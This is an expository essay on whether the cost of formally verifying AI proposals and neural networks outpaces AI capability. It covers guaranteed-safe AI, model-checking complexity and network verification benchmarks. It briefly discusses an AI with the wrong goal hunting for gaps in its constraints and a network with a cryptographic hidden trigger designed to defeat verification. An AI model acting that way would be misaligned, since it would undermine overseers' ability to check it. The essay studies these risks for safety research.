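# Whether the cost of verification grows faster than the capability of AI systems

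## What is being verified, and what verification costs

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, a chip or a machine's controller meets a precise description of what it must or must not do. Unlike testing, which tries a sample of cases, a proof covers every case the mathematics describes. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) traces the field to the 1980s and notes that by 2000 engineers routinely ran automatic provers on chip designs and critical software.

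Some researchers now want to put advanced AI under the same discipline. An AI system would propose a plan, a controller or a piece of code, which would not be used until a machine had checked a proof that it was safe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes "guaranteed safety by design" among its research directions. Nobody would have to trust the AI, because a false theorem has no valid proof, however capable the system is. But proofs about real systems have been slow and expensive to produce, and more capable AI will presumably propose more complicated things. Whether verification stays practical depends on whether proof methods improve as fast as the proposals grow more complex.

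### A robot and ten aisles

A hypothetical warehouse has ten aisles that open onto one corridor. People and a robot go in and out of the aisles to pick goods, but the robot must never enter an occupied aisle.

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, and the English rule is not yet precise. If a person walks into an aisle after the robot has driven in, the robot has not "entered an occupied aisle", though the danger is the same. A formal version has to settle whether this case is allowed. Let r(t) be the robot's location at time t, and let pᵢ(t) be the statement that aisle i has a person in it at time t. The specification is then that the robot and a person are never in the same aisle at the same time: for every t and every i, r(t) = i and pᵢ(t) are not both true.

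That sentence means little without a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions change its surroundings. In this model, time moves in steps, and the robot is always either in the corridor or in one of the aisles. It can move between the corridor and an aisle in one step. Each aisle has a gate that the robot's controller can open or shut. People can leave any aisle at any time but can enter only through an open gate, and the sensors correctly report which aisles are empty. The model allows every movement that the gates permit, without predicting where people will go.

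The proposer is the AI system that produces the plan, controller or code to be checked. For a trip to aisle 3, it might propose this controller: shut gate 3, wait until the sensor shows the aisle empty, drive in, collect the goods, drive out, open the gate. The verifier is the procedure that accepts a proposal only if it is shown to meet the specification in the world model.

One way to show it is to check every possible state. The robot has 11 possible locations, and each aisle has four combinations of gate and occupancy, which makes 11 × 4¹⁰, or about 11.5 million states. A shorter way is to find an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves, so it is always true. The invariant here is that whenever the robot is in an aisle, that aisle is empty of people and its gate is shut. The specification alone is too weak, because it allows the robot to be alone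 in an aisle with the gate open, and a person could then enter at the next step. The stronger condition holds at the start because the robot is in the corridor. It continues to hold because the robot enters an aisle only after the controller has shut the gate and waited for the aisle to clear, nobody can come through a shut gate, and the gate stays shut until the robot has left. The same few cases are enough for any number of aisles.

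People and AI systems can write arguments like this one in a proof assistant, software such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle that mechanically checks each step. The invariant and its proof are a certificate, something that makes a claim easier to check than to establish from scratch.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known scheme for applying these ideas to AI. It has the same three parts as the warehouse example: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model should include all future effects that bear on the specification, overestimating them where it cannot be exact. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification relative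 to the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part. World models range from none at all, through learned simulators that nobody can interpret, to models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law. Specifications range from the intuitions of a panel of judges to a complete encoding of everything humans might want, which nobody expects soon. Verifiers have eleven levels, and only the top three count as giving strong guarantees. Even a strong guarantee need not prove that the risk is zero. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the framework, gives the example of a guarantee that some subsystem's temperature has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C.

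All such guarantees depend on the model's accuracy, and researchers disagree about whether a model can be accurate enough without taking too much work to check. As a partial remedy, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the system while it runs and handing control to a simpler backup if events depart from the model. In the warehouse, a person climbing over a shut gate would show that the world model is wrong, and the robot should stop.

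### Verifying the AI and verifying its output

The framework allows the proof to be about either the AI system or its output, and these are very different tasks. If a neural network steers the robot directly, verifying the AI means proving that the network's response to every possible sensor reading keeps the robot safe. That is a claim about a vast array of learned numbers. Verifying the output means examining only the route or controller that the network proposes, and the robot stays in the corridor if the proof fails.

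Tegmark and Omohundro rely on this difference when they argue that people can demand safety proofs for recommended actions even from an AI whose workings nobody understands. They expect that the verified code that eventually runs will generally not be a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a readable model of the environment may be easier to get than a readable version of the system acting in it, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than any program that plays it well. They call this an empirical question that could go either way in a given domain.

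The choice between verifying a network and verifying its outputs also affects how often verification must be repeated. A proof about the network holds until someone retrains it, while proofs about outputs are needed for every new proposal. The exception is a proposal for a controller that will run for years, in which case verifying it is ordinary program verification. The choice also affects the size of the object being verified, since a network a thousand times larger may still propose the same six-step gate routine.

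### Five costs

Talk of "the cost of verification" runs together at least five expenses.

Somebody has to write the specification and the world model. For the robot this takes an afternoon, most of it spent on questions such as whether an arm reaching over a gate counts as a person in the aisle. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the task as routine in the design of automatic controllers but increasingly hard in open-ended settings, and give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, write in *The proof is in the spec* that AI now does much of the proof work and that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Their company sells that kind of expertise, but the observation is consistent with proofs taking less work, since the other tasks then make up more of the total.

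Proof search means finding an argument that the proposal meets its specification. In the warehouse, this means finding the condition about the gate. Proof search is hard in general because, as Tegmark and Omohundro put it, a proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with the length allowed. For a sense of scale, consider Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

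Proof checking confirms that each step of a given argument follows, which takes less work than finding the argument. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the Metamath proof language that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Very long proofs can still take substantial computing resources to check, however. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, reports that its author ran out of memory when he tried to compile the Fermat proof on his own computer. He succeeded on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

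After a checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, a person must still read the statement and decide whether it is the right one. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that looks correct but is trivially false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. Two lines are easy to read, but statements of larger theorems can depend on much more code. An AI system from the company Axiom recently proved the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem, in Lean. The file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines of code, of which about 5,600 hold the definitions that matter.

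If the warehouse adds a second robot, or a supplier updates the sensor software, part of the verification has to be redone, and more of it if the parts of the proof depend heavily on each other. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British government research programme on these methods, Ammann wants stores of proofs to which a new fact can be added without rechecking everything else. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest repeating verification deliberately, by approving a system only for a limited period, after which it must pass again or shut down. A shorter period makes each proof easier but requires proofs more often.

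If W is the cost of writing the specification and model, and N proposals and M later changes follow, the total is roughly

W + N × (search + checking + review) + M × (redoing).

The terms do not share a unit. Some are measured in processor-hours and others in hours of scarce experts' time. A ten-minute delay is harmless when verifying a power-station design but too long for a robot waiting in a corridor. Some terms are also easier to spread across many systems. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that once good specifications and scalable proof methods exist, each new AI system will cost much less to verify than the first. In other words, they expect that W is large but the other terms can become small.

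The terms also grow at different rates. Doubling the warehouse to twenty aisles raises the number of states in the state-by-state check from 11.5 million to about 23 trillion, but the invariant, its proof and the one-line specification do not change. Adding a second robot to the ten-aisle warehouse increases the number of states only elevenfold, but the old controller is no longer safe. If both robots are in aisle 3, the first to leave opens the gate, and a person can walk in while the other is still there. Somebody has to devise a new controller and a new invariant, and a person should probably consider whether the specification should also forbid collisions between robots. How fast verification cost grows therefore depends on which cost is measured, which method of proof is used and how the system grows.

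### What "capability" could mean

Capability is just as loosely defined. A more capable proposer might make longer plans. If the verifier has to follow a plan move by move, the number of possible histories multiplies at each step, because people may act differently each time. Where there is an invariant, a property that holds after any number of steps, the verifier can check that instead of following every history.

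It might also coordinate more interacting parts, which can break a proof that worked before, as in the example of the second robot. Less familiar strategies can also involve hazards that the world model doesn't represent. Suppose the proposer notices that the robot can stand in an empty aisle and reach through the shelving to take goods from the occupied aisle next door. The world model records the robot as being in a single place, so the proof goes through even though the robot's arm is beside somebody's head. More proof search can't fix this. Someone must realise that the model needs extending and then extend it.

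As AI gets better at writing proofs, however, verification takes less expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that had historically taken experts years. ARIA, the agency behind Ammann's programme, had planned to fund specialised AI that could use its verification tools. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that ARIA dropped the plan because it expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the needed skills anyway.

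So better proof-writing lowers the cost of verification, while the other kinds of capability tend to raise it, though not always. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves properties of the software layer through which an AI agent acts, and treats the agent as free to choose any action that the layer lets it request, so the proof still holds if the agent becomes more capable. But the kinds of capability usually arrive together in the same model, and Ammann judges that the ability to check AI-written software has so far not kept pace with the speed at which AI writes it.

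There are four views on where this leads. The pessimistic view is that the cost of verification must grow faster than capability, because each part added to a proposal multiplies the number of situations to check. The opposing view is that an AI able to devise complicated proposals can also supply the proofs, leaving the verifier only the easy job of checking them. A third approach is to prove only a few coarse or local properties, such as the rule about aisles, and allow the rest of the plan to be arbitrarily complicated. The fourth is synthesis, which computes the system from its specification so that it is correct by construction and needs no separate proof.

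## The argument from complexity theory: too many states to check

The strongest support for the pessimistic view comes from theorems about model checking, a form of verification in which a program works through the states a system can reach. A person supplies the world model and the specification but doesn't have to think of an invariant or write a proof. The program then either confirms that the specification holds or prints a sequence of events that breaks it. A verifier that had to judge an AI's proposals without help from the AI would work much like this.

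### One aisle, eight states

Suppose the warehouse has only one aisle. The robot is in the corridor or the aisle, the gate is open or shut, and the aisle is empty or has a person in it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. One thing happens at a time. As before, the controller shuts the gate, waits for the aisle to clear, drives the robot in, drives it out, and opens the gate.

At the start the robot is in the corridor, the gate is open and the aisle is empty. From there, either a person can walk in or the gate can shut. The model checker lists the state each event produces, then does the same for each new state. If the gate has shut behind a person, the only possible event is that the person leaves. If the gate is shut and the aisle is empty, the robot can drive in or the gate can reopen. Once inside, the robot can only drive out. The search ends when every event leads to a state already on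 the list. It finds five states and eight transitions between them, and the robot and a person do not share the aisle in any of the five. The other three states, in which the robot is in the aisle with a person, an open gate or both, are unreachable.

If the instruction to wait is missing, the checker reaches a forbidden state in three events: a person walks in, the gate shuts, and the robot drives in. The checker prints that sequence so the engineer can see what to fix.

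Some specifications do more than forbid certain states. One might require that people can never lock the robot out of the aisle for good, so that it can still get in from every reachable state. Engineers write such requirements in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) gave an efficient method for checking them. The checker starts with the smallest part of the formula, here "the robot is in the aisle", and labels the one state where it is true. It then labels any state from which a single event leads to a labelled state, and repeats this until nothing changes. After three rounds all five states have the label, so the requirement holds.

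The method makes one pass over the states and transitions for each part of the formula. On the computers of the time, Clarke and colleagues could check systems with several hundred states in seconds, and they expected the method to be useful for systems with up to a few thousand.

### How the number of states grows

A system of ten components with ten states each has 10¹⁰ possible states, and a system of a hundred on/off variables has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A checker that handled a billion states per second would finish the first system in ten seconds, but the second would take it about 40 trillion years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more variables in the same time, because adding ten variables multiplies the number of states by 1,024.

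This exponential growth in the number of states with the number of components is called state explosion, and it is the basic argument for the pessimistic view. Adding a component may take the proposer a few lines of text, but it multiplies the verifier's work by ten. If a better proposer can coordinate twenty such components instead of ten, the number of states goes from 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰. If the verifier relied on computing power alone, that power would have to grow exponentially to keep up with steady growth in the proposals.

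### What the theorems measure

A cleverer algorithm might not need to check so many states. Complexity theorists study such questions by asking how much time or memory the best possible algorithm needs on the hardest input of each size. Their results on model checking can look contradictory because "size" sometimes means the number of states and sometimes the length of the engineer's description of the system.

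The requirement about locking the robot out belongs to computation tree logic (CTL), a branching-time logic in which each moment can have several possible futures. Clarke and colleagues proved that the time to check a CTL formula is at most proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the number of states and transitions. Linear temporal logic (LTL) instead describes single runs of the system, as in "in every run, anyone who enters the aisle eventually leaves". *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) gives the time to check an LTL formula as linear in the size of the model but exponential in the length of the formula. The growth is exponential because the checker may have to track every combination of unfinished obligations. If a formula contains ten obligations, any of their 1,024 subsets may be unfinished at a given moment.

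Specifications are usually short, so the exponential dependence on the formula's length rarely matters in practice. It might matter more for AI, because a specification of a society's criteria for acceptable risk would be much longer than a one-line rule about robots and aisles.

Engineers describe a system's components and the rules by which they interact, rather than writing out 10³⁰ states. This description can be exponentially shorter than the list of states. *Complexity Results for Model Checking* (Cheng, 1995) gives the example of a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places. A net with ten places, each holding at most nine tokens, fits on one page and can have 10¹⁰ states. CTL and LTL checking are both PSPACE-complete in the length of such a description. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of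 the input, however long it takes. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, in the sense that a fast algorithm for any one would yield fast algorithms for all the others. Almost all complexity theorists believe that no such algorithm exists.

The memory needed for verification does not have to explode, even though the time probably does. *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Branching-Time Model Checking* (Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper, 1999) showed how to check CTL in space polynomial in the program's description. Roughly, the method holds a small part of the search in memory at a time and recomputes the rest when needed. This would help a verifier that ran out of memory, but it would not make a 40-trillion-year check feasible.

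In *The complexity of model checking concurrent programs against CTLK specifications*, Lomuscio and Raimondi extended the result to systems of several agents, where a specification may also refer to what each agent knows, such as whether one robot knows that an aisle is empty. The problem remains PSPACE-complete with these statements about knowledge, but more expressive logics can make it harder. Kupferman and colleagues proved that checking a concurrent program is complete for exponential time when the specification is written in the µ-calculus, which can define properties by repeated approximation. Theorists have proved that the hardest problems in that class need exponential time, so for this logic the pessimist's argument doesn't rely on a conjecture.

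All these results assume a finite number of states. When programs can use unlimited memory, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe. Adding a forbidden action to the end of a program that contains none produces a new program that is safe exactly when the original never finishes. A perfect safety checker could therefore also decide which programs finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. A practical verifier avoids this problem by sometimes returning "not proved". That result is safe if the AI's unproved proposals never run, but it can mean rejecting harmless proposals.

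### Plans and policies

This difficulty mostly disappears for one important kind of proposal, a fixed sequence of actions in a deterministic world model, where each action has exactly one result. If the AI proposes a sequence of 1,000 actions, the verifier simulates it once and examines the 1,001 states along the way, whether the model has a million other states or 10³⁰. The AI may have needed an enormous search to find the sequence, but the verifier doesn't have to repeat that search, and a plan twice as long takes only twice as much computation to check. Verification of such plans can therefore easily keep pace with capability.

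Once something in the environment can act on its own, the proposal has to be a policy, a rule that chooses each action based on what has happened so far, and it must be safe against every possible response. If people in the warehouse have four options at each step, there are about a trillion possible histories after twenty steps. A thousand simulations would cover at most a thousand of them. A model checker does better because it merges histories that end in the same state, so its work depends on the number of states rather than the number of histories. But this brings back state explosion, and the policy itself makes it worse. A controller with twenty on/off flags in its memory can multiply the number of states by about a million. This is probably the most direct way in which a more sophisticated proposal takes more computation to check.

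Most tasks people want a capable AI to do in the physical world need a policy, because other people, machines and the weather are unpredictable.

### Four ways to avoid visiting every state

Researchers have spent four decades looking for ways to check a system without visiting each of its states. Apart from abstraction, which removes detail from the model, four techniques have mattered most. Each relies on a particular regularity and doesn't help where that regularity is missing.

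Symbolic model checking handles whole sets of states at once. The formula "gate 3 is shut" describes half the states of the ten-aisle warehouse in four words. The standard data structure is the binary decision diagram (BDD), a flowchart of yes/no questions about the variables in which identical branches are merged. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, cites a 1992 paper by Burch and colleagues titled *Symbolic model checking: 10²⁰ states and beyond*. According to *Improving Efficiency of Symbolic Model Checking for State-Based System Requirements*, by Chan, Anderson and colleagues, the limit is then the size of the diagram, which depends on the system's structure.

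The diagram's size can also depend heavily on the order of the questions. For example, a diagram that checks whether two 20-bit counters hold the same value has 62 nodes if the questions alternate between the counters, comparing one pair of bits at a time. If the questions cover all of one counter before starting on the other, the diagram needs a separate branch for every possible value of the first counter, and it has more than three million nodes. For some functions, including the middle digits of a product, every order produces a very large diagram. Vander Meulen and Pecheur (2011) add that BDDs have worked poorly on systems whose parts run at their own pace and rarely synchronise.

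Partial-order reduction suits those loosely connected systems because when events don't affect each other, their order makes no difference to the outcome. If ten gates each shut once, independently, there are 3,628,800 possible orders, which together pass through 1,024 combinations of open and shut gates. Alur, Brayton and colleagues explain in *Partial-Order Reduction in Symbolic State-Space Exploration* that one representative order is enough to verify local properties, and it passes through only 11 combinations. The saving disappears if each gate's behaviour depends on the others. According to Donaldson, even where the method works well, the reduced number of states usually still grows exponentially with the number of concurrent components.

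Symmetry reduction exploits the interchangeability of some components. *Symmetry in temporal logic model checking* (2006) surveys its many versions. If all ten aisles in the warehouse are alike, the checker needs to track only how many aisles are in each condition and the condition of the robot's own aisle, not which aisles have people in them. This reduces the 11.5 million states to 1,166. With twenty aisles, 23 trillion states fall to 7,931, and the growth is no longer exponential. This is the best case for the technique. Donaldson notes that symmetry in a ring of components, where each deals only with its neighbours, reduces the number of states only by a factor proportional to the number of components, and that a system with no symmetry gets no reduction. If every aisle in the warehouse had its own layout and rules, all the original states would remain.

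Bounded model checking looks only for violations that occur within a fixed number of steps, k. It expresses the existence of one as a single logical formula:

Start(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ Bad(sₖ)

Here s₀ to sₖ are successive states, and ∧ means "and". The checker passes the formula to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. For the one-aisle controller that didn't wait, the solver would find a solution at k = 3, which describes the accident. The checker doesn't need to list visited states, and modern solvers can handle formulas with very many variables.

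If the solver finds no violation, it has shown only that the system is safe for up to k steps. Clarke and Lerda (2007) explain in *Model Checking* that there is always some length by which any violation would have appeared, so checking further is pointless. But the computable bounds on this length are often so large that the checker cannot reach them. For instance, a fault that occurs when a 100-bit counter overflows appears only after 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

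Small checks find most errors in practice. Donaldson's group used one of these bounded tools on the rules of two programming languages for graphics processors. Every problem they found appeared in an example of modest size, and much larger searches found nothing more after they corrected the rules. Donaldson compares the resulting confidence to what more systematic testing would provide. That is valuable to a language designer, but it is weaker than the guarantee a proof-based scheme for AI is supposed to give.

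### Worst cases and real systems

The hardness theorems are about the worst input of each size, so they don't imply that a typical chip or controller is hard to check, and many are not. In *Model Checking*, the abstract of a lecture on 27 years of work against state explosion, Clarke grants that it is inevitable in the worst case but reports considerable progress on kinds of systems common in practice. *From Quantified CTL to QBF* (2019) likewise calls state explosion the main limitation of model checking but describes the techniques against it as "impressively successful".

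Formal verification has had its clearest success with computer chips. Intel had to recall a large number of Pentium processors because of a design error, and researchers soon showed that formal verification could have caught it. Clarke and Lerda report that many semiconductor manufacturers were using model checkers by 2007, partly because chips consist of logic gates whose meaning is simple and exact.

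GPUVerify, a tool Donaldson helped build, shows how a single structural fact can greatly reduce the work of verification. It checks programs for graphics processors, which run thousands of threads at once, for data races. A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory location without coordination and at least one of them writes to it. Checking thousands of threads together was infeasible. But a race always involves exactly two threads, so GPUVerify checks one arbitrary pair and assumes very little about what the rest might do to shared memory. If no pair can race, the program has no races, however many threads it runs.

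GPUVerify handled the majority of programs in real benchmark collections. It raised false alarms when the absence of a race depended on values that other threads had written, because it discarded those values. Its speed was also erratic, and an optimisation that simplified the program under test could make checking much slower, often for no apparent reason. Donaldson concludes that the unpredictability of its automated reasoning, not the size of the programs, ultimately limited GPUVerify. This is awkward for both sides of the argument, because checking time did not explode with program size, as the pessimist would expect, but nobody could predict how long a given check would take.

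A pessimist could reasonably reply that chips and graphics programs have exploitable structure because human engineers put it there, largely so that they could understand their own designs. An AI without that constraint might find that the best-performing design is one in which every part depends on every other. I know of no theorem that rules this out, and the record with human designs can't settle it. However, a verifier can still limit its work to, say, an hour per proposal by rejecting whatever it can't check in that time. The theorems guarantee that it will then reject some safe proposals, but they don't establish whether those include the ones people most want.

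Donaldson expects AI to transform much of formal verification but doubts that it will do the same for model checking, because "a clever language model cannot make the state space of a system smaller". AI could help modestly without removing the underlying limits, for example by adjusting a solver's settings when a small edit breaks a check that used to succeed, or by speeding up research on new algorithms.

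One objection is that searching for proofs is also intractable in general, yet AI has become good at it. Donaldson answers that writing a proof seems more like programming than like solving a worst-case instance of a hard search problem. This is an expert's impression, not a theorem, but the warehouse example suggests why it may be right. Whoever designed the robot's controller had a reason for making it shut the gate, and the invariant records that reason, whereas a hard instance of a search problem may have no such reason to find.

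Donaldson's remark about state spaces also applies only when the system is fixed, but an AI could propose a different system that is easier to prove safe. The complexity results limit a verifier most when it works alone on a system that nobody designed to be easy to verify.

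## Verifying the AI system itself instead of its plans

Nobody designed a trained neural network to be easy to verify. Training adjusts its parameters until the outputs are good enough, and no engineer had a reason for any particular value. A verifier that examines the network directly has to reason about those parameters.

### How to state a property of a network

Most properties that network verifiers check have the same form: for every input x in some region X, the output N(x) lies in some set S. For the robot, X might be every sensor reading with a person less than two metres ahead, and S every output that commands a speed of zero. The verifier looks for an input in X whose output falls outside S. If it finds one, anybody can confirm it by running the network once. Showing that there is none is harder, because X usually contains far more inputs than anyone could test.

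A network consists of layers of neurons, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the total. Verification researchers have mostly studied the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A neuron is active when its total is positive and inactive otherwise. For a fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, the network only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants. A verifier can then search for a violation with linear programming, a fast, standard method for systems of linear inequalities. But n neurons have 2ⁿ patterns, so each extra neuron can double the work.

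Suppose a network with two neurons decides how hard the robot should steer. Its input x is the robot's distance in metres from the middle of the aisle, negative on the left and positive on the right, and its output is

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The property is that y never exceeds 0.6 when x is between −0.5 and 0.5. If only the first neuron is active, x is positive and y = x, which is at most 0.5. If only the second is active, x is negative and y = −x, which is also at most 0.5. Both are inactive only when x = 0, and then y = 0. They can't both be active, because x and −x can't both be positive. So y never exceeds 0.5, and the property holds.

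Impossible patterns are common in larger networks too, especially those with few inputs. A network with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, conceivable patterns. But a layer of 50 neurons can divide a region of five-dimensional space into at most about 2.4 million pieces, so six layers can produce at most about 10³⁸ patterns. That is still far too many to list, and a network that takes in a photograph has thousands of inputs.

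### From 300 neurons to 138 million parameters

The five-input network was developed for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers wanted to replace a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks that fit in 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

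*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of these networks when earlier specialised tools could handle only 10 to 20 neurons in a single hidden layer. It also reported that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Solutions to problems in NP are easy to check once found, and here a solution is an input that violates the property. Most theorists believe that any method for solving NP-complete problems must sometimes take exponential time.

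Reluplex, the algorithm Katz and colleagues developed, postpones deciding whether each neuron is active or inactive. It starts with values that may break some neurons' rules and repairs those neurons one at a time. It handles a neuron's two cases separately only after repairing that neuron five times. Katz and colleagues often found that once the algorithm had done this for about 10% of the neurons, each of the rest could be in only one state.

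One property was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved it for 42 networks in a total of about eight hours. A property about distant, slower aircraft took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on the other four. Those 41 proofs needed about 1.5 million splits, or about 37,000 per network, which is far fewer than 10³⁸ but still a lot for 300 neurons.

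Verification tools have improved quickly since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The best tools calculate bounds on each neuron's output. In the steering example, each neuron's output is between 0 and 0.5, so y is between 0 and 1. That range is too wide to prove that y stays below 0.6, so the tool splits the problem according to whether x is positive. In each case one neuron outputs zero, so y is at most 0.5, which completes the proof. Graphics processors can calculate such bounds for many cases at once.

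The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (learned numbers). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 of its properties. Each property required the classification of a single photograph to stay the same under certain small changes, to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. The ACAS Xu properties cover a much larger share of the situations the network might encounter, but that network has only five inputs. Most of the competition's problems likewise cover a smaller share of situations when the network has more inputs, so a parameter count alone gives little idea of how much has been proved.

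The results were weaker for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The competition used two small image-reading transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers had cut the number of layers and replaced one standard component with another to make verification easier. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties within the time limit. Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200, but the designers had removed the cases where they could find a violation, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not expose tools that report false proofs.

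If capability means the size of the network, verification is far behind. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as VGG16 and over two million times as many as these transformers. The VGG16 benchmark dates from 2022, and the 2026 competition included no larger network.

Making a network easier to verify can also make it less useful. Kaulen contributed six image classifiers trained so that small changes to an image would provably not affect the answer. The four that sort small photographs into ten categories were right 57% to 85% of the time, while ordinary networks exceed 95% on the same photographs. Given 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN still failed to settle 5% of 60,000 problems about the six networks. Widening one network raised the share of unsettled problems from 6.6% to 14.3%, but widening another, which Kaulen had trained to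 withstand larger changes, made almost no difference. How hard a network is to verify therefore depends on its training as well as its size.

Language models are hard to verify because of their size, and also because nobody has a formal description of all the requests a person might type or of all harmless replies. Researchers therefore have to simplify the task heavily. In the competition's one set of language problems, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a second network, with 128 hidden neurons, sorts the lists into two classes, for example to detect whether someone is asking if they are talking to a robot. The tools verify only the second network. They try to prove that it gives the right class for every point in a box containing several paraphrases of a sentence. Two tools settled all 1,080 problems, and in 662 of them the network gave the wrong class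 for at least one point in the box.

AI is already reducing the work needed to build these verifiers. Two researchers used Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code to build the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, in two months. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 main problems, against 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of published research. But verifiers also have bugs. The organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. They hope eventually to require a proof with each claim that a property holds, so that a separate program can check the proof.

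### Proofs that verification is impossible in general

Several authors argue that engineering can't close the gap because verifying a capable system is impossible in principle. Their theorems are mostly correct, but they depend on assumptions that often don't hold in practice.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, is the oldest and most general of these results. It concerns properties of what a program does, not how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it. Rice's proof works like the argument about adding a forbidden action to the end of a program, except that it adds a second program chosen to suit the property.

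Rice's theorem assumes that programs may run forever. An ordinary ReLU network finishes after a fixed number of steps, and Reluplex is guaranteed to reach an answer for any such network, though it may take far too long. The theorem is more relevant to an AI agent that calls a network repeatedly and stores notes in a memory without a fixed limit. Even then, it rules out only a checker that is right about all agents, and people routinely prove properties of particular programs.

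Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, takes a view of cost closer to the pessimistic one. Yao assumes that more capable systems can represent more complicated functions, and measures this with a number m. The proof takes a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and builds a system that acts safely for settings of the variables that make the formula true and unsafely for the rest. The system is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for all 2ᵐ settings. Checking this is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as proving that an instance of an NP-complete problem has no solution. An unsafe system fails on at least one of the 2ᵐ settings, so its error rate is at least 2⁻ᵐ, and the proof also covers verifiers that tolerate any lower rate.

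This is essentially the result that Katz and colleagues reported, except that they asked whether a violation exists and Yao asks whether there is none. The competition includes networks built in this way from logical formulas, half of them satisfiable. The formulas have up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all 100 problems. Random formulas of that size are easy for modern solvers, and the theorem, like those on model checking, is about the worst case, so these results don't contradict it.

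Yao then argues that society will demand error rates below one in a billion from powerful systems, and that verifying this is intractable for any sufficiently complex system. The proof doesn't support the claim of intractability. Once m reaches 30, 2⁻ᵐ is smaller than one in a billion, so a tolerance of one in a billion is too loose for the proof to apply. When m is below 30, a computer can try every setting, because there are at most about 540 million. Random testing would also work for larger m. If about three billion random inputs produced no failure, a tester could be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in a billion, as long as the inputs in use were like those in the test. The theorem is an obstacle only to verifying that a system makes no errors, or that its error rate is far below one in a billion.

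Many people who want proofs want no errors at all, and Yao gives a good reason. A capable system pursuing the wrong goal would look for rare situations in which its constraints fail, so its average behaviour is a poor guide. But this is a reason to worry about the worst input to a given network, which every proof already covers, whereas the hardness theorem is about the network that is hardest to verify. That matters if a person or an AI deliberately makes a network hard to verify. Yao describes a network with a hidden trigger that depends on a secret cryptographic key, so that proving the network safe or unsafe would be as hard as breaking the cryptography. A cautious verifier would reject that network, along with any harmless ones it couldn't tell apart from it.

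Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that the limit does not depend on computing time. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A random string has high complexity because no much shorter program can print it. Hasan writes an AI's input, its output and the policy it must follow as a single string x. The theorem is that no fixed, sound proof system can prove statements of the form "x complies with the policy and has complexity greater than n" once n is large enough. If one could, a short program could search through all proofs, find the first such statement and print its x. That program would consist of a fixed amount of text plus about log n digits to specify n. For large n, it would be shorter than n, contradicting the proof that x has complexity greater than n.

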